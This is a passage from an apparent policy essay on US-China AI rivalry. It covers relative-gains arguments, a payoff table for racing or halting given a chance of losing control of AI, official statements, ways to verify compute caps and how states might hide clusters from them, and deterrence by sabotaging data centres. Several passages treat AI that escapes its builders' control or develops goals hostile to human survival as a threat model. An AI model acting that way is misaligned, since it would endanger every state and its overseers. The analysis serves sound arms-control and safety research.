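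Neorealists have a strong case against limits on AI because AI could increase almost every kind of power. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI agents that work like skilled employees would let a country turn money into labour. A state with more chips could have a larger workforce without a larger population.

The military danger is greater. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a defence that stopped most of the missiles that survived an attack. A country with both capabilities could threaten a nuclear power without much fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case a "strategic monopoly", in which other states survive only if the leader allows it. Mearsheimer's concession about survivable nuclear forces would then no longer apply.

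A lead could also grow if AI takes over AI research. Suppose capability doubles every six months and one state is six months ahead, so its best system is twice as capable as its rival's. The leader's system then becomes good enough to make its research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress, or ten doublings, and its system is 1,024 times as capable as the rival's.

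A state that loses such a race might be unable to retaliate, so the threat of future punishment could not sustain cooperation. The large gain from winning also makes cheating more tempting, and in Coe and Vaynman's model greater temptation requires closer monitoring. A cautious government might therefore refuse a training limit even if it thought its rival would probably comply.

This argument is weakest in assuming that research becomes ten times faster. New models need chips, power stations and experiments, which AI cannot produce instantly. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If research became only twice as fast in the example, the leader would end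 up four times as capable. That is a serious advantage, but a rival might overcome it, especially if it could steal or imitate the leader's models. However, nobody knows whether research will remain only about twice as fast, and a government that fears losing has reason to prepare for the worst case.

### A system that nobody controls

The reply to the neorealists is that a powerful system is an advantage only if its builder can control it, because an uncontrolled system could harm its builder as much as anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues accept both the danger of a rival gaining an advantage and the danger of losing control. They write that a state that loses control of its AI "jeopardizes the security of all states".

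For example, suppose the first state to build a controllable superintelligence gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If the system is uncontrollable, each loses 100. A state that races alone always finishes first, and if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. If both halt, each gets 0. The last column uses Grieco's formula with k = 1, which adds the gap between the two states' results to the leader's result.

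| Chance of losing control | Race alone | Both race | Halt while the rival races | Race alone, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | 23.5 |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 17 |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | 4 |
| 30% | −23 | −30 | −37 | −9 |

If its rival races, a state always does better by racing too. If its rival halts, a state that cares only about its own gains should also halt once the chance of losing control is above about 9 per cent. At k = 1, this threshold rises to about 23 per cent. Below these thresholds, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Above them, each state is willing to halt as long as it is confident that the other will.

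Experts' estimates are close enough to these levels to affect the decision. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, put it at 20 per cent in 2023. In the example, a government that accepted those figures might halt at k = 0 but not at k = 1. The result also depends on the size of the loss. If each state stood to lose 1,000 instead of 100 from losing control, even a government with k = 1 should halt once the chance is above 3 per cent.

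Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would do the same, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Amodei said something similar about slowing down.

But the danger has this effect only if governments believe in it. A government might think loss of control is likely in general but trust its own laboratories to avoid it. It might also want to stop just short of the dangerous level, where the most useful systems would be, and two rivals could disagree about where that level is. The loss-of-control argument therefore supports a halt most strongly when both governments think the danger is high and neither thinks it can manage the danger alone.

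### How much the two governments accept

An essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, came close to the loss-of-control argument, warning that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

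Other Chinese sources are similarly mixed. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that an official Chinese safety framework warns that AI may become self-accelerating. Yet the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. A company with that view would see little need for a ban, but would also have less reason to fear that a small American lead could become decisive.

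American officials have not moved as far. The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and he said of superintelligence that "It may be too super." But IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he had opposed curbs on AI at the summit. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he had also opposed them in September, when Xi urged safeguards.

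Both governments thus publicly accept that AI could be dangerous. Neither has said that it would give up capability to avoid the danger, and a training limit would depend on their willingness to do so. China's statements on extinction are stronger, but they are also easier to make, because a country that is behind has more to gain from a general slowdown. Each side has grounds to suspect the other's warnings. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's safety warnings deserve attention but should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

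### Checking a limit on computing power

A limit on training is easier to verify than a limit on software, because training the largest models requires thousands of expensive chips. The table summarises four verification methods. Its descriptions of their maturity are judgements based on published work, and governments may have better methods that they keep secret.

| Method | What it detects | What might leak | Maturity in 2026 |
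|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Undeclared stocks | How much computing power a country has and who uses it, including its armed forces | Partial, because smuggling is common and China makes some of its own chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether the chips are training a model, and how large the run is | Model weights, training methods and customers' data | Untested between rivals |
| Measuring power use | Very large undeclared sites | Little from satellites, more from detailed meter readings | Usable now for large sites |
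| Devices on chips | Where a chip is and perhaps what it has computed | Little if the device works as described, a great deal if it contains a backdoor | Early products for location, experiments for use |

**Counting chips** is most practical at the factory. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could record each new chip and follow it to its buyer. Finding chips already in use is much harder. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, reports from owners, intelligence and surprise inspections to find the rest.

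How accurately inspectors must count chips depends on the cap. If they accounted for 99.9 per cent of 3 million chips, a state could use the missing 3,000 to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations in about four days, but would need more than a year to exceed a cap of 10²⁶. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, but it also leaves states free to build more dangerous systems.

**Inspections** could show what the declared chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would later provide a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors could check just a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1 per cent of a site's chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include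 at least one of those chips about 95 per cent of the time.

Such records contain what a rival most wants to know. Repeating part of a training run requires the data, the code and some version of the weights. A secure enclave, like those that could protect joint tests, might limit disclosure to whether the fingerprints matched. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first.

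**Power use** can reveal a large site without anyone going inside. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellites can see the cooling systems, substations and power lines of such a site. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the draft treaty's cap in 12 days, but it needs only about 1.4 megawatts, which would be easy to hide in a factory.

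Detailed electricity readings might also show what a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work and pause together, so power use rises and falls sharply. These swings can damage the grid, so operators already use batteries and software to smooth them, which would also hide the signal from an inspector.

Devices on chips could replace some visits by inspectors. A trusted computer can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could report a chip's location. Tamper-resistant devices that record how a chip is used are less advanced.

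Chinese officials have reason to be wary of an American device inside their computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, and Nvidia said they did not. Even publishing the device's design would not prove that the factory had followed it.

All four methods measure computing rather than what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear treaties rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. There is no comparable way to detect harmful results from AI before they happen. A compute cap is therefore the easiest of these limits to verify. Verifying a capability halt would depend on testing a rival's unreleased models, the kind of work most likely to expose secrets.

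A ban on research is harder still to verify, because a researcher can develop a better training method without leaving a visible trace. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblower protections. These would probably work better in the United States than in China, because employees of American AI companies already criticise their employers in public. American officials could then object that the same rule would restrain their side more.

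### Telling military from civilian clusters

In Vaynman and Volpe's comparison, the technologies hardest to limit are those whose military and civilian uses are both hard to tell apart and closely integrated. Large AI clusters have both features. The same chips can train a model to read medical scans or to choose targets, and the building looks the same either way. Clusters also serve many customers at once. The Pentagon has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022, so an inspector at a commercial data centre might be close to military secrets.

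A compute cap avoids part of the problem because it applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors do not have to tell a medical model from a military one. They must still distinguish training from ordinary use, which is becoming harder because developers now often train a model by having it attempt millions of problems and rewarding the good attempts. Most of the computing in this kind of training goes into producing answers, as it does when the model serves customers.

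States could make inspections safer by keeping large training runs at sites built only for training, which would be as isolated as nuclear fuel plants. Moving military and commercial customers elsewhere would be expensive, but a rival would be able to learn less from an inspection. Two rival governments could do this before agreeing on a cap, since neither would have to reduce its total computing power.

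### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that seemed likely to give one country a monopoly on power or to escape that country's control. A state might secretly disrupt a training run and, if that failed, attack the data centre. Each state would hold back from such projects because it expected its rival to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

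The arrangement uses relative-gains fear as a means of enforcement. A weaker state can threaten the leading state's project directly, so it does not have to accept an unequal limit or trust a promise. To make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

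However, an AI project is a less obvious trigger than a nuclear attack. A missile launch is a single event that satellites can detect, while AI improves through many training runs and small changes in method. Governments could disagree about when ordinary competition has become an attempt at a monopoly. If progress suddenly sped up, the decisive stage might be over before a rival noticed.

The threat of sabotage also deters a state only if the sabotage is likely to work. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a monopoly and lose 5 if a rival wrecked its project. It should go ahead if the chance of successful sabotage is below two-thirds. If it cut that chance from 80 to 50 per cent by spreading its chips among several protected sites, the threat would no longer deter it. An attack would also achieve little after training had finished, because the developer could keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

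Threatening to bomb data centres also creates a danger of war, because a strike in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. If a government is unwilling to take that risk, its threat is empty, and if it is willing, a mistaken report could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This suggests that a state may let a rival acquire a dangerous capability even when it has the means to attack.

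Greater openness could make the arrangement more stable, but it brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Information that reassures a rival about a data centre's purpose may also show the rival where to attack it, and under MAIM each side would have announced that it might attack. States would therefore have a strong reason to hide the sites their rivals most needed to see.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also permit sabotage, by letting its members disrupt a project that threatened to create superintelligence. But the members would have agreed on numerical limits beforehand, so a government would know which training runs could provoke an attack. Its rival would have inspection reports as well as its spies' guesses.
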